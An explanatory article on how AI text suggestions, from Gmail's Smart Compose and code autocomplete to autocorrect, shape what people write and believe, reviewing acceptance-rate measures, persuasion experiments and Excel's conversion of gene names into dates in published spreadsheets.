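# How accepting AI text suggestions changes the opinions people express

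## What text suggestions are and how their effects are measured

A text suggestion is text that software offers a writer, who can accept it, change it or ignore it. Phone keyboards, email programs, code editors and chatbots all produce them. Longer suggestions now mostly come from large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Engineers built the early systems to save people typing. Researchers later began to study whether suggestions that favor one side of a question change what people write about it and what they believe afterwards.

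YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, based on US polling and published in September 2026, found that 17% of people use AI to write at least weekly, up from 12% in August 2025, while 51% never do. Text suggestions probably reach more people than this, since many people wouldn't think of their phone's autocorrect as AI.

### Four forms of assistance and their defaults

Inline autocomplete suggests a continuation at the cursor, often in grey, which the writer usually accepts with the tab key. The suggestion can be the rest of a word or a couple of sentences.

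Ready-made replies answer an incoming message. *Who Wrote this?* (2022) defines them as short, complete and plausible. Google's Smart Reply is the best-known example. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) reported in *Smart Reply* that the tool already assisted with 10% of the replies people sent from phones in one of Google's email apps. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes how it worked. One model estimated whether an email was likely to get a short reply. If so, the system searched a stock of responses for good candidates and typically offered three. Engineers also had to decide what range of answers people would see, even for a simple question like "Are you free on Monday?", so a last step made sure that if two of the three suggestions meant yes, the third meant no.

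Autocorrect replaces what someone typed unless the writer notices and undoes it.

The fourth form is a whole passage that a model drafts or rewrites, usually at the writer's request. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) observed people using a chatbot for an essay. Participants asked it to suggest ideas, expand their text, finish an essay from their first paragraph, review their writing, or write the entire essay. A request for light editing can still change the content. When the researchers asked a model to fix only the grammar of a student's essay on self-driving cars, it changed the student's claim that the perks of the cars did not outweigh the cons to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite.

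These forms differ in what happens when the writer does nothing. Autocomplete and ready-made replies leave the text unchanged until the writer accepts a suggestion, though with a ready-made reply a single tap accepts a complete message. Autocorrect inserts the software's version unless the writer rejects it, and a drafted passage stays as it is unless the writer edits it.

Defaults matter because people often leave them unchanged. In an experiment on answering emails, reported in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), participants given a fully drafted reply accepted it without edits in 25.8% of cases and discarded it to write their own in fewer than 2%. According to the summary of the same experiment in *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), people given whole drafts became editors and finished faster, while those given sentence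 suggestions kept a greater sense of agency and wrote more original content.

Surveys of ordinary use have found similar results. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) found that workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, but only 6% with no change at all, across tasks that included data analysis and software design as well as writing. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 14% of those who write with AI said they had used it for entire documents or messages that they sent unedited. They may still have read those drafts closely and found nothing to change.

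### How Smart Compose produced a suggestion

Smart Compose, Gmail's autocomplete feature, is an old system, but it shows the steps clearly. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives an insider account of it.

With each new keystroke, Gmail sent a server a request based on the text so far, the subject line, the previous email if there was one, the date and time, and the writer's locale. The date helped the system offer "Happy Thanksgiving" in the right month, and the locale determined whether it spelled "behaviour" with a u.

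A language model then assigned each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary a probability of coming next. Google had trained the model on emails written by Gmail users, drawn from a collection of about 8 billion English messages.

To suggest phrases rather than single words, the system used beam search. It kept a few promising continuations, extended each with its most likely next words, kept only the best results, and repeated this until a continuation reached the end of a sentence or a length limit. If the writer had stopped in the middle of a word, the first word of each continuation had to begin with the letters already typed. For example, when the previous email read "Thursday is great!" and the writer had typed "I will work on T", the system offered the rest of "Thursday".

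Finally, the program gave each continuation a confidence score to determine whether to show it. The score was the logarithm of the continuation's probability, adjusted for length. The adjustment is necessary because a phrase's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so long phrases tend to score lower. For example, a three-word phrase with word probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 has a probability of about 0.50, lower than a single word with a probability of 0.6. Averaging the logarithms, the simplest adjustment, gives the phrase the equivalent of about 0.80 per word, so it ranks higher. Gmail displayed only the top suggestion, and only if its score passed a threshold, which the engineers set according to how often they wanted suggestions to appear.

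The team required nine out of ten requests to finish within 60 milliseconds, so it did not use larger models that predicted text better.

Smart Compose was meant to predict what people were going to type anyway, so Chen and colleagues tested it by comparing its suggestions with what people had actually written. With one of the smaller models they tried, one-word suggestions matched the real text about 85% of the time, and five-word suggestions matched 32% of the time. Most of the mismatches were presumably harmless differences in wording, but they mean that a person who accepts a longer suggestion will often send something different from what they would have written alone.

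The suggestions could also be biased in ways nobody intended. After "I am meeting an investor next week", test versions suggested "Did you want to meet him", but they suggested "her" when the same sentence was about a nurse. Google responded by removing every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

### Seeing, accepting, expressing and believing

Suppose a town plans to close a street to cars, and a resident is writing a comment about the plan. Her software suggests "which would hurt local shops", and she glances at the phrase and presses tab to accept it. Her neighbours read the comment and think she opposes the plan, but when a pollster calls a week later, she says she supports it.

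Nothing in this story is contradictory, but it contains four separate events, and researchers need different evidence for each.

The first is exposure, meaning that the writer saw the suggestion. Software logs can show that a suggestion was on the screen, but not that anyone read it. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), writers ignored 64% of the suggestions that appeared after a pause in their typing, and one participant said he read them if he had time or thought he needed to. Researchers sometimes use dwell time, the time between a suggestion's appearance and the user's next action, as a rough sign of reading, but a person who stops for four seconds may be thinking about her own next sentence. Exposure can matter even when the writer accepts nothing, since *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) notes from earlier studies that some writers take ideas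 from suggestions and put them in their own words.

Acceptance is much easier to observe, because keystroke logs record it. The usual summary is the acceptance rate, the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. This rate depends heavily on the interface. In the email experiment with whole drafts, another group could request single sentences. That group accepted 60.5% of suggestions when they had first highlighted the part of the email they wanted to answer, and 36.7% when they had not. A program that shows only its most confident guesses will also tend to have a higher rate than one that shows everything, regardless of how good the underlying model is.

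Accepting a suggestion is weak evidence that a writer agrees with it. The writers studied in *Reactive Writers* (2026) mostly recalled accepting text because they broadly agreed with it, but they also accepted text because it was well phrased, because judging a sentence took less effort than writing one, or because they planned to change it later. Not disagreeing with a suggestion was often enough for them to accept it.

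Expressed opinion is the position that readers find in the finished text, so measuring it requires readers' judgments. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that favoured one side. Independent judges then labelled the sentences one by one. When more than one judge labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time, which is decent agreement.

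An attitude is the position a person reports in a survey, measured separately from the text she wrote. Researchers cannot tell from a single answer whether the suggestions changed anything, so they look for an attitude shift, which is a difference in reported attitude from a comparison group or an earlier measurement. Jakesch and colleagues use the term latent persuasion for influence that arises because a model makes some views easier to express than others. A claim that this influence reaches people's beliefs needs evidence of an attitude shift.

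### Comparing groups

Comparing people who accept many suggestions with people who accept few can be misleading, because the two groups differ from the start. In the social media experiment, participants who probably agreed with the assistant beforehand accepted more of its text. Anyone who looked only at heavy acceptors would find that their opinions matched the assistant's and might conclude that the assistant had shaped views they already held.

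Random assignment deals with this because, if chance decides who gets the assistant, the groups will be alike on average in their prior opinions, writing skill and everything else, including things no one measured. The control group writes without suggestions, so researchers can use it to estimate what the others would have written and believed without them. Researchers need a control group even when they survey everyone before and after, because writing five sentences about social media might itself change someone's mind about it.

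Random assignment only supports comparisons between the groups it created. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly gave 55 people access to a language model for an essay on whether money leads to happiness, while 45 wrote without one. In their most striking result, they report that extensive use of the model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. But participants chose how much to use the model, and people with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let it write for them. The result could well be right, but it has weaker support than it would if it came from comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't.

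Studies in this area often report the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (social media is bad for society) to 1 (it is good). The groups with an assistant differed from the control group by about 0.29 on average, and the standard deviation was 0.58, so d = 0.29 / 0.58 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted writer was further toward the assistant's side than about 69% of the control group. Researchers can also use d to compare results measured on different scales. In the survey afterwards, d was only about 0.2, so the participants' attitudes moved less than their writing did.

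The odds ratio measures effects on outcomes that either happen or don't. If a third of the control group supports a policy, the odds of support are one to two, or 0.5. If half of the group with suggestions supports it, the odds are one to one, or 1, and the odds ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2. Support itself has gone from 33% to 50%, which is one and a half times as much. Writers often describe an odds ratio of 2 as "twice as likely", which makes the effect sound larger than it is. Jakesch and colleagues write that assisted participants were "2.04 times more likely" to argue for social media. This figure is apparently an odds ratio, because it comes from a logistic regression, a method that normally yields odds ratios.

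Demand effects can also mislead researchers. These occur when participants guess what a study is meant to find and give the answers they think the researchers want. For example, a participant who notices that the assistant keeps praising social media may conclude that she is supposed to be persuaded, and change her survey answer without changing her opinion.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask the main attitude question immediately after the writing task, and they later used an open question to ask participants what they thought the study was about. Only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on people's opinions. That is reassuring, although others may have suspected this purpose without writing it down.

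Researchers cannot always hide a study's purpose from participants. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment in which 73% of respondents named political attitudes as one likely reason for the study. The researchers used official turnout records to identify participants who had falsely said they voted, reasoning that people who misreport voting would also misreport their opinions to please. The treatment effects were nearly identical for these participants and for those who reported their turnout accurately.

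The worry that participants do what they think researchers want may be exaggerated in general. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that Mummolo and Peterson (2019) varied how much they told survey participants about the researchers' goals and found that it made little difference to the results. But those were survey experiments, and the finding may not apply to people who have just spent several minutes writing with a tool the researchers gave them. Keystroke logs and judges' ratings can't rule out the problem either, since a participant who thinks she is supposed to use the assistant may accept more of its text.

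## Email and code editors: how often suggestions are accepted, and how often unread

Most published acceptance rates come from email and programming, where companies and researchers log what people do with each suggestion. The rates range from about 10% to about 60%. Much of this variation comes from researchers counting different things, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of.

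### What the rates count

In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) asked 156 people to write four short emails each, such as birthday wishes to a manager or a request for a job reference. Participants wrote one email without help. In the others, they saw one, three or six suggested phrases whenever they paused for a quarter of a second. The phrases were at most four words long and came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is very weak by today's standards.

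On average, participants accepted a phrase from 14.8% of the lists. The rate was about 10% for lists with one phrase, 15% with three and 19% with six, since a longer list gives a writer more chances to find something she likes. But the share of individual phrases that participants accepted fell as the lists got longer, from about 10% with one phrase per list to 5.6% with three and 3% with six. The same logs can therefore make suggestions look more or less popular, depending on whether a company or critic reports acceptance per list or per phrase.

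The study counted a suggested phrase as accepted only if it stayed in the finished email. If a writer accepted a phrase and then deleted it, the researchers counted the list as rejected. Writers may never have looked at many of the lists counted as rejected, because a list disappeared when they kept typing.

Suggestions can make up much of a text even when writers accept few of them. When each list offered one phrase, accepted phrases supplied about a third of the words in an average email. When each list offered three, they supplied 45%. The lists appeared so often that writers could accept a phrase from only one in ten and still get a third of their email that way.

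Acceptance rates are higher when people ask for suggestions. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, 120 people played a legislator's staff and answered letters about topics like health insurance and climate change. One group could request a sentence, and then chose one of five candidates or none. The rates given earlier for this group, up to 60.5%, are the percentage of requests in which people accepted a candidate. People don't request a sentence while they are typing their own, so these rates leave out most of the moments when a suggestion would have been unwelcome. About half of the text in this group's replies came from suggestions.

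The group that received whole drafts edited about three quarters of them. These participants finished three replies in 8.5 minutes on average, compared with 16.4 minutes for people who wrote alone. That is almost three minutes per reply, which is enough time to read a letter of about 100 words and a draft of at most 150 or so. So neither their speed nor the quarter of drafts they left unedited shows that they skipped the reading.

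The largest older figures come from code editors. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) describes CodeCompose, a tool that Meta rolled out to its programmers in spring 2023. CodeCompose showed 4.5 million suggestions to 16,000 programmers, who accepted 22% of them. That rate counts only suggestions that stayed on the screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that programmers "had a chance to see and comprehend" them.

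Meta's rule of leaving out suggestions shown for less than 750 milliseconds is reasonable, because a programmer who is typing quickly doesn't really decline a suggestion that flashes up, but it raises the acceptance rate. Suppose a tool shows 1,000 suggestions, 400 of them vanish in under 750 milliseconds, and programmers accept 132 of the rest. The acceptance rate is 22% with the rule and 13% without it. Even 750 milliseconds is little time to understand a suggestion, since at an ordinary reading speed it is enough for about three words.

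Accepted suggestions from CodeCompose made up 8% of the code that Meta's programmers typed, measured in characters and excluding large pastes. CodeCompose had a higher acceptance rate than the email tool but supplied a much smaller share of the text. Meta's programmers accepted suggestions at similar rates in Python (22%) and C (21%), but suggestions supplied 8% of the Python code and 12% of the C code. The share of the text is probably the better measure of how far software shapes what people write.

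In early data on 934,533 users, GitHub Copilot, a similar tool that is open to the public, had an average acceptance rate of 30%, according to ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted*. The rate rose from 28.9% in users' first three months to about 34% in their sixth. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether it rose because users learned when the tool was helpful, because they checked its suggestions less as they came to trust it, or because people who disliked it stopped using it and dropped out of the average.

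### How newer tools raise the rate

Acceptance rates have become harder to interpret since then, because companies now train their software on what users accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how Cursor does this. Cursor is a code editor whose autocomplete handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. It uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward.

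In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects one, and gets nothing when it shows no suggestion. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so a model trained on this reward will tend to show a suggestion only then. Cursor's engineers could aim for a different acceptance rate by changing the two numbers. Their actual reward also takes account of a suggestion's length, but the principle is the same.

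The new model showed 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If people used the editor as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The rate rose because the software stopped showing many suggestions that people would have ignored.

In a smaller study, *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) added a filter to a coding tool at their research center. The filter used signs like typing speed and recent acceptances to guess whether a programmer would want a suggestion, and blocked the request if the chance looked low. Before the change, programmers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4%. Afterwards they accepted 486 of 1,422, or 34.2%. But if the 768 requests the filter blocked are counted as suggestions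 that weren't accepted, the later rate is 22.2%. Even that smaller increase may have had other causes, because the study compared two periods and had just nine regular users.

Some recent acceptance rates are low. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions that 113 programmers at a large technology company had received. The error rates of the paper's model for predicting acceptance imply that programmers accepted only about one in ten suggestions in the most recent part of the data.

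One of the best predictors of whether a programmer would accept a suggestion was how often they had accepted suggestions in the past week. A suggestion's length and its similarity to the code above it did not clearly distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones. This could mean that some people accept out of habit. But Jiang and colleagues had no measure of whether a suggestion did what the programmer wanted, which presumably matters most, and programmers with high acceptance rates may simply have had work that suited the tool.

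GitHub has moved away from relying on the acceptance rate. In October 2025, GitHub's *The road to better completions* explained that the company had first tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions. It now also tracks how many characters people accept and keep. Its new model did 20% better than the previous one on that measure, and the acceptance rate rose by 12%.

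### Accepting first and checking later

GitHub's newer measure takes into account that people often delete suggestions they have accepted. Sometimes they accept a suggestion just to get a better look at it.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied 21 programmers who each spent up to about 20 minutes on a coding task with Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled each segment as one of twelve activities, such as writing new code, checking a suggestion or waiting for one to appear. They accepted 34% of 1,024 suggestions, and individual rates ranged from 14% to 61%.

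One of the labels, "deferring thought", meant accepting a suggestion without fully checking it and planning to check it later. Participants used it 61 times. One sensible reason to do this is that accepted code appears in the usual colors that help programmers read it, while a pending suggestion is grey. Another is that Copilot sometimes offered a longer piece of code one line at a time. An early line could refer to something that only a later suggestion would define, so a programmer had to accept the first lines before she could tell whether they made sense.

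Participants accepted 98% of suggestions when they deferred thinking about them, but this is close to true by definition, because the label describes accepting a suggestion. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. In about half of the deferred cases, they started checking right after they accepted. When Mozannar and colleagues included this later checking, the average verification time rose from about 3 seconds to 15, so a measure that stopped at acceptance would have missed most of it.

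If each of the 61 labels refers to a different suggestion, programmers deferred thought on about one in six of the suggestions they accepted. This doesn't measure how many they never read, because the label included a plan to check later. No label fitted a programmer who was paying attention to the work but accepted a suggestion without intending to check it. Participants may also have been reluctant to admit doing this in a study run by researchers from their own organization.

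Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferred thought inflates acceptance rates, and they recommend counting the suggestions that are still in the code after, for example, ten minutes. This survival rate is a better measure of whether a suggestion was useful, but it can be a worse measure of whether anyone read it, because unread text is very likely to survive. If one programmer accepts ten lines, reads them carefully and deletes nine, while another accepts ten lines and never looks at them again, the survival rate is 10% for the first and 100% for the second.

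### Planting wrong suggestions

Giving people some suggestions they should reject tests more directly whether they read them. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Tab or Not to Tab* with students in the second introductory programming course at Temple University.

The researchers built a code editor extension called Clover. When a student paused, Clover used Google's Gemini 3 model to suggest a single line of code, which the student could accept with the tab key. Some suggestions were attention checks, lines that conflicted with what the student was trying to do. For example, a student who needed a counter to go up (count++ in Java) might get a line that made it go down (count--). Students failed the check if they accepted the line and left it unchanged, and passed if they ignored it or immediately changed or deleted it.

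Students had 15 minutes to get used to the tool and then up to an hour to solve a standard exercise called the rainfall problem. They did not know in advance that some suggestions would be deliberately wrong. Fifty-six students completed the study, and the researchers excluded one whose average dwell time was extreme.

The average student received about 73 suggestions, ignored half of them, and pressed tab on about 35, but immediately edited or deleted 18 of those. The acceptance rate was about 48% if every press of tab counts. The study counted only suggestions accepted unchanged, including a few that students typed out by hand, which gives a rate of about 25%. Ten of the 55 students never used tab to accept a line without changing it, while a few did so very often.

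The average dwell time before a student acted was 12.2 seconds, with individual students' averages ranging from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds. Twelve seconds is a long time to look at one line of code, so students probably spent much of it thinking about their own program or looking at something else.

Hutchison and colleagues then compared students using rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show how closely students' order on one measure matches their order on another. Students who accepted suggestions with tab more often also tended to fail attention checks more often, a strong correlation of 0.73. Students with longer dwell times tended to fail fewer checks, but that correlation was only −0.26. With 55 students, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in twenty.

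Hutchison and colleagues chart the distribution of students' failure rates but don't report the average or how many planted lines each student received. Their correlations are about which students failed more often than others, so they don't show whether the typical student accepted a tenth of the wrong lines or most of them.

Students' failure rate on the checks was only weakly correlated with the number of tests their programs passed (−0.17), as was their tab acceptance rate (−0.10). Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero in a group of this size. This may be partly because results were close to all-or-nothing, with 22 students passing all 26 tests while some had programs that wouldn't run at all.

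Students who accepted a line quickly, without reading it closely, could still check it by running the program. They ran their programs 15.5 times on average, and those with shorter dwell times tended to run them more.

### What a failed check measures

At least some of the 0.73 correlation between students' tab acceptance rates and their failure rates comes from how the two rates were calculated. The planted lines counted toward the tab acceptance rate, so every time a student accepted one with tab, both her acceptance rate and her failure rate went up. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that students who accept a lot of suggestions don't read them.

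A larger problem is that students' acceptance rates could correlate with how many checks they fail even if no student read more than any other. Leaving the planted lines out of the acceptance rate would not fix this. Suppose nobody in a class reads any suggestions and students differ only in how often they press tab. A student who presses it 80% of the time will fail about 80% of the checks, and one who presses it 20% of the time will fail about 20%, so the correlation would be almost perfect.

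To learn whether someone is judging the suggestions, we need to compare how often she accepts good ones with how often she accepts bad ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 90 good suggestions and 10 planted ones:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions accepted | 72 of 90 (80%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| Planted suggestions accepted | 3 of 10 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Overall acceptance rate | 75% | 20% |
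| Gap between good and planted | 50 points | 0 points |

Ben is as likely to accept a wrong line as a right one. He might be writing his own code and occasionally pressing tab without looking. Ana accepts most suggestions, but she notices most of the wrong lines. Ben still looks more careful on both measures in the correlation, because he accepts fewer suggestions and fails fewer checks.

Psychologists call the ability to tell good from bad *sensitivity*, and a general tendency to say yes *response bias*. The gap between how often people accept good suggestions and how often they accept bad ones helps show whether they are judging what they accept, but how much wrong code ends up in a program depends on the number of wrong lines they accept, which is three for Ana and two for Ben.

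Clover's logs contain enough data to calculate each student's gap, but Hutchison and colleagues do not report it. The estimate would be rough, because ordinary language model suggestions are sometimes wrong too and can't be treated as uniformly good. With only ten planted lines per person, one extra acceptance also changes the gap by ten points.

Even a good estimate of the gap would not separate people who don't read suggestions from people who read them but don't understand them, a distinction that matters for beginners. In *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2023) watched 19 students in a first programming course use Copilot for the first time while thinking aloud. Some "drifted" from one incorrect suggestion to the next and got lost. A student who drifts may be reading every line closely, so telling her to pay more attention probably wouldn't help much,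 though it might help someone who presses tab without looking.

### From code to opinions

When people write about politics or society, an acceptance rate still depends on its denominator, and pressing tab still leaves the same record whether or not the writer has read the suggestion. It is much less clear whether people writing about their opinions read suggestions more or less carefully than programmers do.

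Reading suggestions less carefully may do more harm when people write opinions than when they write code, partly because an opinion can't be tested by running it. A programmer can accept a line before thinking about it, because an error message or a failed test will often reveal a mistake. If a resident accepts the phrase "which would hurt local shops" in her comment on a street closure, her only check is to read the comment, and once she has posted it, other people will take it as her view.

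An opinion is usually much easier to check than a line of code, because a writer can often tell immediately whether a sentence says what she thinks, while a programmer has to work out what a line will do. In the email study by Buschek and colleagues, participants shown one phrase at a time took 2.4 seconds on average to accept it. That is plenty of time to read four words, which gives some reason to doubt that people accept short phrases blindly. The link between prior agreement and acceptance in the 2023 social media experiment also suggests that people paid at least some attention to what the assistant's text said.

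Researchers could adapt attention checks to opinions by asking people for their views, waiting a while, and then planting suggestions that contradict those views. If someone who strongly supports the street closure accepts "this plan would be a disaster for the town", she has failed the check about as clearly as a student who accepts code with a counter that goes the wrong way. Researchers could estimate how well people are judging the content by comparing how often they accept sentences they agree with and sentences they disagree with.

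But this test only works for people who already have a view. If someone has never thought about the street closure, there is no right answer to compare her choice with. She may read a sentence for or against it carefully, find it reasonable and keep it. Yet she may be the person whose opinion the suggestion is most likely to affect. Milder suggestions are also hard to judge, since a supporter of the closure might agree that it would hurt some shops.

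Suggestions changed the wording of emails in Buschek and colleagues' study in a harmless way that no attention check would catch. In the birthday messages, phrases with the word "lovely", such as "have a lovely day", were 14 times as common when people wrote without suggestions. Phrases from "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common when they wrote with them. Both are appropriate in an email to a colleague, so a participant could have read every suggestion closely and still have written a different email than they would have without suggestions.

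## Autocorrect: gene names changed in published spreadsheets

Autocorrect changes text without the writer's approval, unlike the suggestions in email programs and code editors, so a writer can miss a change. Researchers can rarely count the missed changes, because they don't know what the writer meant to type. Gene names are an exception. Spreadsheet programs have been turning some of them into dates for more than twenty years, and a date is never the right entry in a list of genes, so researchers can count the errors in published papers.

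### How a gene becomes a date

Geneticists refer to each gene by a short symbol. SEPT2 was the symbol for septin 2, and MARCH1 for "membrane associated ring-CH-type finger 1". When someone types or pastes SEPT2 into Microsoft Excel, or opens a text file that contains it, Excel's default settings convert it to 2 September. The cell shows "2-Sep", but Excel adds the current year and stores the date as a number, counting days from the start of 1900. For a conversion in 2025, that number is 45902. If a researcher notices the date and changes the cell's format to text, the cell shows 45902 instead of SEPT2, and she has to retype the symbol.

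Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues (2004) first described the problem in *Mistaken Identifiers*. They were testing two programs for analysing genetic data, and some gene names kept coming back as "unknown". They traced this to Excel and listed 30 gene names that it turned into dates. Excel also treated some laboratory codes as numbers in scientific notation, so 2310009E13 became 2.31E+13. The team found converted names in LocusLink, a carefully maintained public database, so researchers could pick up the errors without making any mistakes themselves.

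### Counting the errors in published papers

Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, measured how many of these errors reached publication. They collected 35,175 Excel files of supplementary data that 18 journals had published alongside papers between 2005 and 2015. Their script treated a column as a gene list if its first 20 rows contained at least five gene symbols, then searched the whole column for dates and similar errors. The researchers opened every file the script flagged and found only ten false alarms.

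Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one converted gene name. The 987 affected files contained 23,861 converted names, or about 24 per file. In 166 of those files, a reader had no other information, such as the gene's location, to work out the original name. Even an expert can't always guess it from the date. *Gene Updater*, which presents a repair tool, points out that "Mar-01" could have been either of two genes, MARCH1 or MARC1.

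Ziemann and a new group of coauthors repeated the count on a larger scale in *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021). They expected the rate to have fallen because the 2016 paper had received a lot of attention. They screened 166,139 open-access articles from 2014 to 2020 that had a word beginning with "genom" in the title or abstract, and found that 11,117 came with Excel gene lists. Their script flagged 3,470 of these. The team then opened the files and removed 34 false alarms, which left 3,436 articles (30.9%) with gene name errors. The yearly share stayed between 28.1% and 32.9%, with no downward trend after 2016.

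The higher overall figure doesn't mean the problem had become worse. The new method gives about 30% for 2014 and 33% for 2015, which the first survey also covered. The difference is partly because the new script also detected five-digit numbers like 45902. These made up about 16% of the errors in a sample of affected files, so without them the share would be roughly 26%. The rest of the difference presumably comes mostly from the much wider range of journals.

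A program now repeats the screen every month. The July 2026 report in *Gene Name Error Monthly Dashboard* (Ziemann, 2026) lists errors in 80 (19.5%) of the 410 articles from May 2026 that had gene lists. The drop from 30.9% may be a real improvement, but nobody checked these results by hand, and the program now downloads articles in a different way.

### How the errors got past authors, reviewers and editors

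Excel converted the names without notice, and the wrong cells could be scattered among thousands of rows. Abeysooriya and colleagues write that reviewers have limited time for supplementary files and that journals had no system for catching the errors. But anyone who thinks to check can easily find them by sorting the column, which moves the dates and numbers to the top. Some errors were visible even without sorting. Ziemann and colleagues found several in the first few lines of files, which suggested to them that nobody had reviewed those files properly.

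Prestigious journals had higher error rates than average. In *Cell*, 39 of the 74 papers with gene lists had errors. Abeysooriya and colleagues suspect this is because papers in such journals come with more and longer lists, though they didn't test the idea. A rough calculation supports it. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes, and Excel turned the symbols of around 27 into dates. A list of 100 genes picked at random has about a 13% chance of containing at least one of the 27, while a list of 1,000 has about a 76% chance.

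The 30.9% is the share of papers with a surviving error, and the surveys can't show how many papers had errors that someone caught before publication. If half of all papers with gene lists had a conversion at some point, errors survived in about 62% of those papers (0.309 / 0.5). If 90% had one, errors survived in about 34%. Nobody knows the true number, but even if every paper had a conversion at some stage, authors, reviewers and editors still failed to remove all the errors in 31% of them.

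The correct gene name is usually clear and a published spreadsheet is finished work, so it is usually possible to check whether an error remains. Logs of accepted code suggestions rarely allow this, because they don't usually record whether an accepted line was wrong or whether the mistake stayed in the finished program.

This case is limited as evidence about AI writing tools because Excel converts gene names to dates by fixed rules, not with a language model. Changing SEPT2 to a date also expresses no opinion, so the surveys can't show whether people's beliefs change when software inserts text they don't notice.

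It is also unclear whether people would miss more or fewer changes in ordinary prose. A sentence from a language model usually fits the text around it, so it should be harder to notice than a date in a column of gene names. But a resident who writes three sentences about a street closure will probably read them more carefully than anyone reads row 4,000 of a supplementary table. Researchers may also have made little effort to find errors in gene names because, as some have argued, the errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions.

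### Warnings, new names and a new setting

For many years the main remedy was to tell people about the problem. Zeeberg and colleagues published several workarounds in 2004, but noted that all of them required users to stay alert, and hoped Microsoft would stop making conversion the default. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which names human genes, also tried to publicize the relevant settings. According to its *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020), the committee realized it could never reach everyone who lists genes in Excel.

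So the committee renamed the genes during 2019 and announced the changes in its new guidelines in 2020. *Genenames.org* (Tweedie, Braschi and colleagues, 2020) lists the new symbols, such as SEPTIN2 for SEPT2, MARCHF1 for MARCH1, MTARC1 for MARC1 and DELEC1 for DEC1. The committee is reluctant to change symbols because a change can cause confusion and, for a gene linked to a disease, could lead to a wrong diagnosis. Researchers who worked on these genes had mixed reactions at first.

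The Verge reported that the committee had renamed 27 genes. Many people wondered why it was easier to rename human genes than to change Excel. Elspeth Bruford, the committee's coordinator, told the site that Microsoft had little incentive to change features that many other people used.

Microsoft eventually let Excel users switch off some automatic conversions, though at first not the one for dates (Fifadra, 2022, *Control data conversions in Excel*). It added dates to the setting in October 2023 (Fifadra, 2023, *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*). But Microsoft left conversion on by default, so the setting only helps people who know about it and use it.

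Even researchers who have switched conversion off aren't fully protected, because colleagues often share data as plain text files, which don't store Excel's formatting. Suppose 90% of researchers have switched conversion off, and a file passes through four people's computers. The chance that at least one of them still has conversion on, which is enough to change the gene names again, is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

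Changing the default for everyone would avoid this, and it might inconvenience other users less than Bruford's answer suggests. According to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, switching the option off keeps JAN1 as text, but Excel may still turn JAN-1 or JAN 1 into a date. So people who type dates with a hyphen or a space would probably notice little difference. But some databases export dates in forms like 01JAN2026, and their users would presumably have to convert them by hand.

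Excel can also warn users when it is about to convert data in a text file they are opening, and let them load the data unchanged. This should work better than a warning in a journal, because users see it while they can still prevent the error. But they have to understand what they are choosing. One user commented under Microsoft's 2022 announcement that they had clicked "Convert" when Excel asked about large numbers, then spent two hours trying to undo it. Others complained that neither the settings nor the warning worked at all. These are only a few anonymous comments, and some may come from people with a different problem.

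No experiment has directly compared these remedies. There is fairly good evidence that general warnings did little, since the error rate stayed flat for years after a well-publicized paper. The case for changing the program's default or the gene names rests mostly on logic, because nobody has to notice a conversion if the program doesn't make one.

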